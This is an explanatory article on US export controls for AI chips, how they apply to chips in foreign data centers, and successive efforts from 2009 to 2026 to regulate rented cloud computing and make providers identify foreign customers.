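# US export controls on AI chips, cloud computing and foreign customers

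## How American export law reaches computing power

The United States restricts who abroad may obtain the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these restrictions. It has widened them in stages since October 2022, chiefly to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to build AI models. In November 2026 it began to require licenses for chips in foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, as well as for chips sold to Chinese buyers. BIS's reason, given in the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is that advanced models can support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

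An AI chip's designer, manufacturer, owner and user are often different companies. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make most of them. A cloud company or an investor then buys the chips, already built into servers, and either runs its own data center or places the servers in one that another firm operates. The user is often a separate AI developer that rents the chips by the hour or the year and runs its own software on them over a network, sometimes from another country. Renting out computing power and storage in this way is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes a branch of this business that has grown in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where data centers rent out graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI runs)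 to customers in countries such as China. Shipping the same chips to those countries would require an American license.

The renter never takes possession of a chip. Most of the legal difficulty with cloud computing comes from that fact.

### Items, and what people do with them

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under it. The central term in ECRA is "item", which the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines as a commodity, software or technology. The definition does not include services. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a chip design.

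ECRA lets the government control three acts. An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. A reexport is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. If a company in Kuala Lumpur sells its servers to the firm that already operates them, that is a transfer even though the servers don't move.

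Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), an employer needs a license to show a foreign engineer a controlled design if it would need one to send that design to the engineer's home country. The home country is the one where the engineer most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents and certain protected persons, including refugees, are not foreign persons under the rule. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* limits deemed exports to technology and source code, which excludes object code, the compiled form in which people ordinarily run a program. A foreign student in Boston therefore does not receive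 an export merely by running a calculation on a controlled chip.

ECRA covers some conduct as well as items. Congress allowed controls on "specific activities of United States persons", wherever they are, and BIS uses that power for work connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and certain military-intelligence users. Outside those fields, the statute mostly does not cover an American who provides a service abroad without supplying an item.

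### Measuring a chip

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in the values it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip on which developers trained many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

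1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation, it doesn't depend on which format a manufacturer uses to quote speed. The H100 does about half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8, so its TPP is the same for both. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but TPP excludes that gain.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, according to the law firm Cleary's account of the December 2024 and January 2025 rules. An H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also controlled if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a manufacturer could sell several small chips that together matched the performance of a controlled one.

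Under the regulations as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a license applicant reports the total TPP of a shipment by adding up the TPP of every chip in it. A server with eight H100s has a total TPP of about 127,000. In November 2026, BIS chose a threshold of 12 million for rented computing power, which corresponds to roughly 760 H100s.

### From Taiwan to Malaysia

American export law governs an H100 chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a company installs in Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States.

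The EAR cover everything inside the United States and every item of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts, generally more than 25 percent of the value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. For AI chips, however, BIS relies mostly on the foreign direct product rule, which applies regardless of the amount of American content. BIS applies the rule to a chip in two steps.

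The first concerns how the chip was made. A chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which a "major component" is the product of such technology. A major component is any piece of equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One such American machine is enough, and TSMC's factories contain many, as do practically all other advanced chip factories. Cleary reports that in December 2024, in guidance issued alongside rules on chipmaking equipment, BIS told companies to presume that any integrated circuit had been through at least one such machine. The chip must also belong to a controlled category, which the H100 does because of its TPP.

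Whether the export rules cover a chip also depends on its destination. Until January 2025, the rule for AI chips applied mainly to chips bound for listed groups of countries, so a chip going from Taiwan to an ordinary Malaysian buyer could fall outside it. That month BIS published the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced, which extended the reach to every country. BIS formally rescinded most of the scheme in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) highlights as a major development.

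So the shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport under American law, a later sale to Thailand would be another, and a handover to a new user in Malaysia would be an in-country transfer. BIS warns readers not to assume that every item subject to the EAR needs a license. Whether any of these moves requires one depends on where the item is going, who will have it and what they will do with it.

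### When a license is needed

The simplest license requirement depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for chips is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under an American arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* counted 22 of them at the start of 2025, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Haiti and Zimbabwe. For these purposes China includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so BIS names it separately in the rules. Exporting advanced chips to all these places requires a license, as does exporting them to some other countries that BIS lists for security reasons. Since November 19, 2026, exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have also required one, because BIS sees a raised risk of diversion there. Diversion is the movement of legally exported chips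 to a buyer or use that would have needed a license.

A license requirement can attach to the end user instead. BIS names individual companies and institutions on its Entity List. On November 17, 2023, it added a much broader test for AI chips, which requires a license for any company that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the company itself operates. Under a destination rule alone, a Chinese group could have used a subsidiary in Singapore to buy chips it could not import into Shanghai. The Diffusion Rule moved this test to a different part of the regulations, and after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that it did.

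The headquarters test applies only to the company that receives the chips, so a Malaysian-owned data center passes it even if all its customers are Chinese.

BIS can still control items by their end use. It has long required licenses for items that will go into a supercomputer in China, for example, regardless of who sells them. The November 2026 rule extends this approach to data centers that provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

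Three buyers of H100s in Malaysia in December 2026 illustrate how these grounds combine. An American cloud company that serves American customers needs no license, because BIS exempted companies with a US headquarters from the new license requirement for Malaysia, on condition that the exporter files reports. A Malaysian company with local customers needs a license because of the destination. The subsidiary of a Chinese company needed one even before the new requirement, because of its parent. If the Malaysian company also wants to rent most of its chips to a developer in Beijing, it needs permission for that use too, and would still need it if BIS dropped Malaysia from the list.

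End-use rules, and parts of the foreign direct product rule, depend on what a company knows. The EAR define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is so, which officials may infer when a company disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning them. A seller who ships a thousand servers to a newly founded trading firm without asking where they will end up cannot rely on ignorance as a defense. A seller who asked and received convincing lies may still lack "knowledge" under this standard, and much enforcement depends on distinguishing between these two kinds of seller.

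Exporters can apply to BIS for a license to ship controlled chips, and the policy BIS uses to review applications can matter more than the license requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular buyer, use and safeguards without presuming an outcome. BIS also applies a presumption of approval, usually for allies. It can therefore change policy a great deal without changing the list of controlled chips. In January 2026, BIS made chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second eligible for case-by-case review for China and Macau, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. The H100 falls within those limits. It still needs a license to go to China, but BIS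 no longer reviews applications for it under a presumption of denial.

A license can carry conditions too. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company that receives the chips to screen its customers rigorously and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. These conditions control cloud computing, but BIS can impose them only on a company that needs its permission for the chips.

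### Why a rented chip is a different matter

When a developer in Shanghai rents a thousand H100s that have been in Malaysia for a year, the chips stay where they are. The developer sends in its data and software over the internet and gets back a trained model. No commodity crosses a border on its behalf, and neither does any American technology, unless the data center shares controlled software or designs with it. The developer has bought a service, and ECRA has no category for services. BIS took much the same view in official opinions from 2009 onward, and in July 2026 Freshfields still wrote that the EAR did not generally control remote access unless a controlled item was exported in the process.

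Another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), does extend to services. Once a president declares a national emergency over a threat that arises wholly or largely abroad, the president may regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury Department's embargoes rest largely on this power, and they routinely cover banking, insurance and consulting as well as goods. A contract to rent computing power to a foreign company is also such a transaction, whether or not anything leaves the country. For that reason, presidents used IEEPA rather than ECRA when they wanted American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

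According to the U.S. Code, the government kept the EAR in force under IEEPA, an emergency statute, until August 2018, when ECRA gave them a permanent basis. The EAR already regulated items, and Congress kept that design in the new law.

IEEPA and ECRA each reach cases that the other covers poorly. IEEPA applies to persons and property under American jurisdiction, so it can bind an American cloud company in its dealings with a customer in Shanghai, but it is much less effective against a Malaysian company that rents to the same customer. It also depends on a declared emergency that the president must renew every year, and Congress exempted personal communications and informational materials from it. Through the foreign direct product rule, ECRA applies to chips even when their owners have no other connection with the United States, but it does not clearly cover the computing power those owners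 sell.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that ECRA covers. Latham & Watkins quotes Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version, as arguing that under existing law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely on American chips.

BIS issued a rule in November 2026 without waiting for the Senate to act. The rule regulates chips according to what their holder does with them, and does not regulate the rental contract. An in-country transfer includes a change of end use, so on BIS's reading a data center that takes on a large Chinese customer long after its chips arrived has made a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license for it. This argument relies only on wording that has been in ECRA from the beginning, but it is hard to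 reconcile with McCormick's account of the same statute. BIS also now makes a claim about the legality of data centers that were already serving such customers before the rule, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable."

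## 2009 to 2023: chips are controlled, rented computing is not

The view that a rented chip falls outside export law goes back to an advisory opinion that BIS issued on January 13, 2009. An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to someone who asks how the regulations treat a particular set of facts. Companies had begun to sell computing capacity over the internet, and an unnamed inquirer had asked how the EAR applied to them. BIS issued two more opinions on cloud computing, in 2011 and 2014. None of the three dealt with China or AI.

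### Three advisory opinions

The inquirer had described a service whose customers stored data or ran programs on the provider's machines, while the provider could not see what they were running. BIS (2009) concluded that the EAR did not cover this service, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. That conclusion applied only to the computing itself, so a provider that also sent the customer controlled software, or an unpublished manual on using the system, would be exporting those items.

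BIS then considered who the exporter is when a customer abroad produces a controlled design on rented machines and downloads it. BIS did not regard the provider as the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of the export. The customer could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. This seems to have left nobody with a duty to apply for a license, unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent.

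BIS already regulated remote use in one part of the rules. It let companies ship certain high-performance computers without a license on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. In the 2009 opinion, BIS confirmed that this condition still applied after a computer went into a data center, even though the EAR did not cover the service the data center sold. But the condition did not apply where nobody could tell which machine a user had reached. This was a large exception, because cloud software assigns each job to whatever machines are free. The January 2026 licensing rule for China also sets conditions on remote access.

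BIS also told the inquirer that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service was not subject to the EAR. Successive administrations later tried to impose this duty by other means.

The 2011 opinion, which BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page lists as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", concerned cloud companies in the United States that employ foreign network administrators, who may see controlled technology stored by customers. Showing such technology to a foreign person is normally a deemed export. BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, and so makes no deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors that data. The lawyer Clif Burns objected, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), that a deemed exporter is by definition someone who has not exported anything in the ordinary sense. The objection looks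 sound, because the deemed export rule depends on who releases the technology and to whom. Burns also noted that BIS had not addressed the customer, who might be liable for putting controlled data where foreign administrators could read it. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) likewise warned clients that the two opinions dealt with few situations and left the burden of compliance on the user.

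In 2014 BIS extended its reasoning to software. An inquirer had asked about online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that the seller is not exporting software, because the foreign user only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The inquirer was particularly concerned with certain encryption software that needed a license for export to many foreign governments. BIS saw no basis for requiring a license if those governments merely used the software on an American server, though it noted that technology might still be exported. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that someone who runs Photoshop on a remote server uses it exactly as they would if it were installed at home.

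These opinions were limited, but the cloud industry had little other guidance. BIS warned in 2009 that any departure from the inquirer's facts might change the result, and according to Latham & Watkins it never intended the opinions as a comprehensive set of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), another law firm, noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing and that no other export agency had issued formal guidance. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with allowing online software services to grow quickly, since providers did not have to treat each customer's visit as a possible export. In those years the EAR were still issued under IEEPA, which extends to services, so BIS's conclusion came from the wording of its own regulations. The statute itself became an obstacle to controlling cloud services only with ECRA.

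Under a June 2016 rule on cloud data, a company can send unclassified technology or source code abroad, or store it there, without this counting as an export. The data must stay encrypted from end to end to a high standard, and the company must not intentionally store them in a Country Group D:5 country. An export happens only when the company gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means to read the data, such as a decryption key. The rule made it easier to keep controlled designs on foreign servers but did not affect who could rent computing power.

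### October 2022: controls on the chip

The current controls on AI chips began on October 7, 2022, when BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. A chip needed a license for China if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure of processing performance that BIS later refined and renamed TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Both properties matter for training a large AI model, because developers spread the work over thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to one another.

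BIS also required a license for items going into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations a second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room ten feet high and about 64 feet square. One commenter complained that the rule could stop the shipment of an ordinary laptop if someone used it in such a machine. BIS (2023) kept the definition when it revised the controls a year later, and explained that computers connected over long distances through the internet do not count as a supercomputer. The control depended on the supercomputer's location, so a machine in a country outside the rule was not subject to it, even if a Chinese laboratory ran every calculation on it.

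BIS gave military reasons for both measures. It said China was using advanced computers for military planning, logistics, electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. AI models trained on advanced chips could improve all of these, as well as surveillance systems. BIS added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian industry to the country's military development, made it hard to identify buyers with purely civilian purposes. A commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly rely on older chips made in China, which American controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons but maintained that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, need advanced chips.

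The strategy assumed that a country without the chips would lack the computing power. BIS described the items it had added to its control list as "key gateway items" that Chinese organizations needed and China did not make. It also put the rule into force quickly, later explaining that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The assumption is reasonable for a weapons laboratory, which is unlikely to run secret simulations on someone else's computers. It is much weaker for a commercial AI developer, which needs the results of the computation but does not particularly need to own the hardware.

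### Nvidia's chips for China and the revision of 2023

Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its score is eight times that number, or 4,992, and its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes a second, so the controls only just covered it. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing speed but links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the processing speed of the H100 and slower links. Neither chip needed a license for China under the new limits, though the H800's score was more than three times the threshold.

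In October 2023 BIS wrote that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it controlled. It dropped the transfer-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a chip under control, and the A800 and H800 became controlled. Commenters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and BIS wrote more precise instructions for calculating TPP.

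BIS added performance density to prevent the next workaround. The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimeters, which gives it a density of roughly 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have had a TPP of about 2,500, far below the 4,800 threshold, but the density would have stayed the same. Both halves would have met the second test, which covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

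BIS created a lower tier for somewhat weaker data center chips. It covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters could send these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside both parts of the tier.

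### Chinese companies outside China

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries that BIS lists for national security or missile concerns, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS was responding to credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using and running data centers abroad. Buyers in the newly added countries could expect approval unless their headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, in which case they could expect a refusal.

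BIS introduced the headquarters test for the rest of the world, including close allies such as Japan and Germany. Sellers needed a license there too if they knew that the buyer was such a company. BIS wanted to stop these companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their models there. It plainly had cloud computing in mind, but its rule restricted Chinese companies only when they owned the servers.

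In December 2023, an AI developer in Hangzhou that wanted to use 1,000 H100s could not import them without a license, which BIS would presumably have refused. Its subsidiary in Osaka could not buy them without a license either, because the headquarters test had come into force the month before. But a Japanese company could buy the chips without a license, install them in Osaka and rent them to the developer, which could then train its model over the network and download the result. An American company could have offered the same service from Virginia, on the reasoning of the 2009 opinion. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), confirms that until November 2026 export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the hardware would have required a license.

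BIS read the term "in-country transfer" broadly in 2023, but it did not suggest that a company renting out servers in its own building was making one. When a commenter argued that sending a machine to a repair shop in the same country should not count as a transfer, BIS disagreed, and added that even handing an item to another company for storage changes its end use and end user. But it made an exception for repairs at the owner's premises, provided that the owner "maintained possession and control of the item at their facility". BIS was writing about repairs, not cloud computing, but a company that rents out servers in its own building also keeps possession of them.

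### What the law already prohibited

Some rentals required a license even then. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts the services that US persons provide, as well as the goods. In 2009 BIS advised that a cloud provider would need a license if it knew its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. By 2023 the section also covered nuclear weapons and the military-intelligence services of China and several other countries. An American provider that knowingly rented chips to a Chinese military-intelligence agency without a license would have broken the law, even if the chips never moved.

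How much this achieved depended on what the provider knew. Because the EAR define knowledge broadly, a provider could not safely ignore obvious signs of weapons work. But BIS had said that providers did not have to ask about nationality, and in the service described in 2009 the provider could not see what its customers were running, so a customer who did not disclose a military purpose would often have gone unnoticed. The section also binds only US persons, which covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. BIS confirmed in 2023 that a foreign company is not generally subject to these restrictions merely because it employs an American, though the employee is.

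BIS had used the same section much more aggressively against chipmaking. From October 2022, Americans needed a license to deliver or service even wholly foreign equipment for advanced chip factories in China. BIS considered the possibility that a factory served a weapons program significant enough to justify the restriction, and did not require proof for any particular factory. It did not apply similar reasoning to Americans who rented out large amounts of computing power, although one commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out the lack of a matching restriction for supercomputing.

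Two other restrictions did little to prevent rentals to China. The Entity List applies to exports, reexports and transfers of items, so under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, even a listed company could rent computing power as long as it received no controlled software or technology. Treasury sanctions cover services, as BIS reminded the inquirer in 2009, but they bar dealings with particular countries and persons, and China as a whole was not embargoed.

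### Early proposals

Soon after BIS issued the 2022 rule, a public commenter warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. The commenter added that even America's partners might give them access to their supercomputers unless governments agreed on common controls over end uses and end users, and asked BIS to clarify its position in light of the 2009 and 2011 opinions. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate, but it did not withdraw the opinions.

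Instead, BIS put questions to the public in the October 2023 rule. In one, it asked for chip designs that would work normally in small groups but could not be combined into a cluster large enough to train a powerful model. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely with each other, but the group as a whole could send or receive no more than one gigabyte a second. The chips would identify each other by cryptographic signatures, with keys held in tamperproof hardware. It would have mattered less who rented such chips, and BIS was prepared to exempt them from its controls. But it needed evidence that the limits would be hard to defeat, and it also asked what the chips would cost and whether anyone would buy them.

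The other main question was about IaaS providers. BIS was concerned about customers who rented computing power to develop large "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military applications. It asked what further rules might be necessary, mentioned know-your-customer requirements as one possibility, and suggested that the rules could apply above some level of computing power, training data or model size. It also asked providers how they would recognize that a customer was training such a model, which the provider in the 2009 opinion could not have done. Comments were due by December 18, 2023.

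## 2021 to 2026: attempts to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which directed the government to propose requiring cloud companies to know their customers. BIS asked whether to impose such a requirement almost three years later, in October 2023. The order does not mention AI or chips. It concerns hackers who rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy on infrastructure, and move to new servers before investigators can get records from the provider. Foreign resellers made this easier because they bought capacity from American companies and passed it on to customers whom nobody may have identified. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) described the problem as a long-standing security loophole.

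Trump based the order on IEEPA, which extends to services, and on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in April 2015. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose two sets of regulations. One would require American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. The other would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country, if they were using American cloud services for cyberattacks.

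The law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could affect many technology companies and expand the government's ability to track people who use internet services. Commerce missed the deadline. It published a notice with preliminary questions in September 2021, received 21 comments, and did not propose a rule until January 2024.

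### Order 14110 and large training runs

By then President Biden had extended the effort to AI. His Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, issued on October 30, 2023, told Commerce to make American IaaS providers report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers and report such training runs. The order referred to cyberattacks because Biden, like Trump, was relying on the national emergency declared over them in 2015 for legal authority.

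Until Commerce chose its own technical conditions, the order set a provisional threshold. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At the H100's 8-bit speed, that is a cluster of about 50,000 chips:

10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500

A foreign developer who rented 1,000 H100s would have needed about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations, even at full theoretical speed, which chips don't sustain in practice. The threshold would therefore have covered only the very largest runs. BIS later set a much lower threshold in its November 2026 rule on foreign data centers.

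### The proposed rule, step by step

BIS's proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on January 29, 2024, combined the two orders. BIS handled it through an office that deals with foreign threats to American communications technology under IEEPA, so the rule would not have been part of the EAR.

The duty to identify customers fell on every US person that offered IaaS, including American resellers. BIS defined IaaS broadly to include virtual servers, whole machines rented to one customer, free trials and proxy services, but not domain name registration. It excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, agreeing with commenters that the 2021 order did not reach them, though a subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity would presumably have counted as a foreign reseller. A Malaysian company that owned a data center in Malaysia had no duties under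 the rule.

Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. The provider would ask every new customer for enough information to tell whether the customer was American, and verify the identity of only the foreign ones. If the customer was a company, the provider would also ask about its "beneficial owners", the individuals who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all these owners were US persons, the provider would have nothing more to do.

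From a foreign customer, the provider would take:

- a name, an address and the place from which the customer would use the service
- for a company, the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to access or manage the account, with the time of each access

Trump's order had also called for national identification numbers, which BIS dropped as burdensome and unnecessary. Providers could verify the rest with documents or other methods, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would also have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account they could not verify. They would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify their programs to the government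 every year.

Under the IaaS proposal, a developer in Shenzhen that gave its true name and owners could still have rented as many H100s as before. Providers would have had to identify the individuals behind an account, whereas the headquarters test in BIS's export controls depends on where a company's ultimate parent is located. If a Chinese group had opened an account through its Singapore subsidiary, the provider would have recorded Singapore as the subsidiary's legal home, but might not have recorded where the parent had its headquarters.

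A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it ran an approved program against abuse, with procedures for spotting and responding to suspicious accounts. In deciding, officials would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared information with other companies. The exemption did not cover reports on AI training.

BIS would have regulated foreign resellers through their American suppliers. A provider could have sold to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the same standard, and the provider would have had to give BIS a copy of that program within ten days of a request. A provider that learned a reseller was not following its program and had not fixed the problem would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

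Under the proposal, a provider would have to file a report within 15 days of a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a covered model, or of learning about one. A reseller would report to its American supplier, which would pass the report on. BIS used the EAR's broad definition of knowledge. In one example, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a covered model.

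The report would identify the customer, estimate the number of operations in the run, give its expected start and end dates, and name the main type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and list any thefts or leaks in the previous four years. BIS left the exact definition of a covered model to later rules. The customer would not need to wait for an answer before starting the run. BIS could recommend precautions to the provider afterwards, or review the transaction under its separate powers over communications technology.

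The Secretary of Commerce could forbid American providers to open or maintain accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services in cyberattacks, or of selling those services to attackers. The Secretary could impose the same ban on everyone in a country where a significant number of people did either. Before acting, the Secretary had to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' competitiveness. A ban would lapse after a year unless the Secretary renewed it.

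This was the only part of the proposal that could have denied computing power to Chinese customers in general. Under the order, it could be used only where there was malicious cyber activity, so a finding that Chinese laboratories were renting American clusters to build commercial models would not have been enough.

### Cost, privacy and foreign competitors

In the 2024 proposal, BIS responded to comments on the 2021 notice. Many commenters supported keeping records on customers, but some doubted that identity checks would work, since skilled attackers know how to get around them. BIS did not really answer this objection. It hoped that flexible programs would let each provider adapt to new threats, and it asked for advice on verification methods. The objection is strong in the case of hackers, who need a few cheap servers for a short time. It is weaker for AI training, because a customer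 who wants thousands of chips for months signs a large contract and usually negotiates with the provider's sales staff.

Most commenters expected the requirements to be a burden on providers. BIS put the total cost at between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. It assumed 25 affected providers for its low estimate and 1,837 for its high one. It allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time to check each new foreign account, at a cost of $39. Even for the high estimate, it assumed only 1,000 such accounts per provider each year, which looks much too low for the four companies that BIS itself said dominate the market. The cost would still be modest for those companies, since a provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would spend $3.9 million on checking them. BIS counted staff time but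 not the business providers would lose if customers gave up because of the delay.

Some commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law, while others hoped it would restore investigators' access to registration records that had become harder to get since the European law took effect. BIS responded that the information it wanted was either unprotected or exempt. It also required providers to restrict access to the records to employees who needed them.

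Other commenters feared that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to cloud companies headquartered abroad. BIS answered that the Secretary would have to weigh American providers' competitive position before imposing a ban. That requirement would not have addressed the loss of customers who objected to the identity checks themselves.

### After the revocation of Order 14110

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers. He left his own 2021 order in place, which provides the legal basis for identity checks, record-keeping and bans on malicious users. That order also mentions customers who sublet computing power, so Commerce could probably still require some checks on a reseller's customers. The training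 reports would need a new order or a different legal basis.

BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule by December 2026. The public record is thin, but in June 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, was still describing identity checks by cloud companies as something for Congress to introduce. BIS has written customer checks into some chip licenses, but Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency still did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. An American cloud company could therefore rent chips in Virginia to a commercial developer in Shanghai with no general federal duty to verify the developer's identity, although sanctions and the rules on weapons work still applied.

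### What a provider can see

The best-known argument for customer checks as a form of AI policy, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), came out in the same month as Biden's order. It proposed a scheme modeled on the rules that make banks identify their clients. Egan and Heim mainly argue that a government can control rented computing power more precisely than chips, because an exporter has little influence over how a buyer uses a chip once it has shipped, while a cloud company can limit a customer's use and suspend access at any time. Reports from providers would also give officials early notice of large training runs. They wanted a regularly updated threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, and similar rules in other countries so that customers could not simply switch providers.

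The last condition is the hardest to meet, and the 2024 proposal did not meet it. The proposal covered American companies, but much of the growth in chip rental to Chinese developers was in data centers owned by foreign companies. A strict US rule could even have left officials knowing less, if customers had moved to foreign providers, which don't file reports.

Any reporting duty also depends on what a provider knows about the work on its machines. Many customers insist that providers not see what they are running, because their data and software are trade secrets. Heim, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers can learn the two most important facts, how much computing power a customer has used and whether it was used to train a model or run one, without reading the customer's data or code.

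The amount follows roughly from the bill, which shows how many chips of which type a customer rented and for how long. But a rough figure may not settle whether a run is above the threshold. Suppose a customer rents a cluster of 60,000 H100s for 30 days and keeps them working at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, a typical rate for a large training run. The cluster is big enough to meet the capacity condition in Biden's order. If the calculations use 8-bit numbers, the total is:

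60,000 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

With 16-bit numbers, the chips do half as many operations, so the total drops to about 6 × 10^25. Only the first run exceeds the order's limit of 10^26 operations, but both runs cost the customer the same. The provider would need measurements from the chips or an honest answer from the customer to tell them apart.

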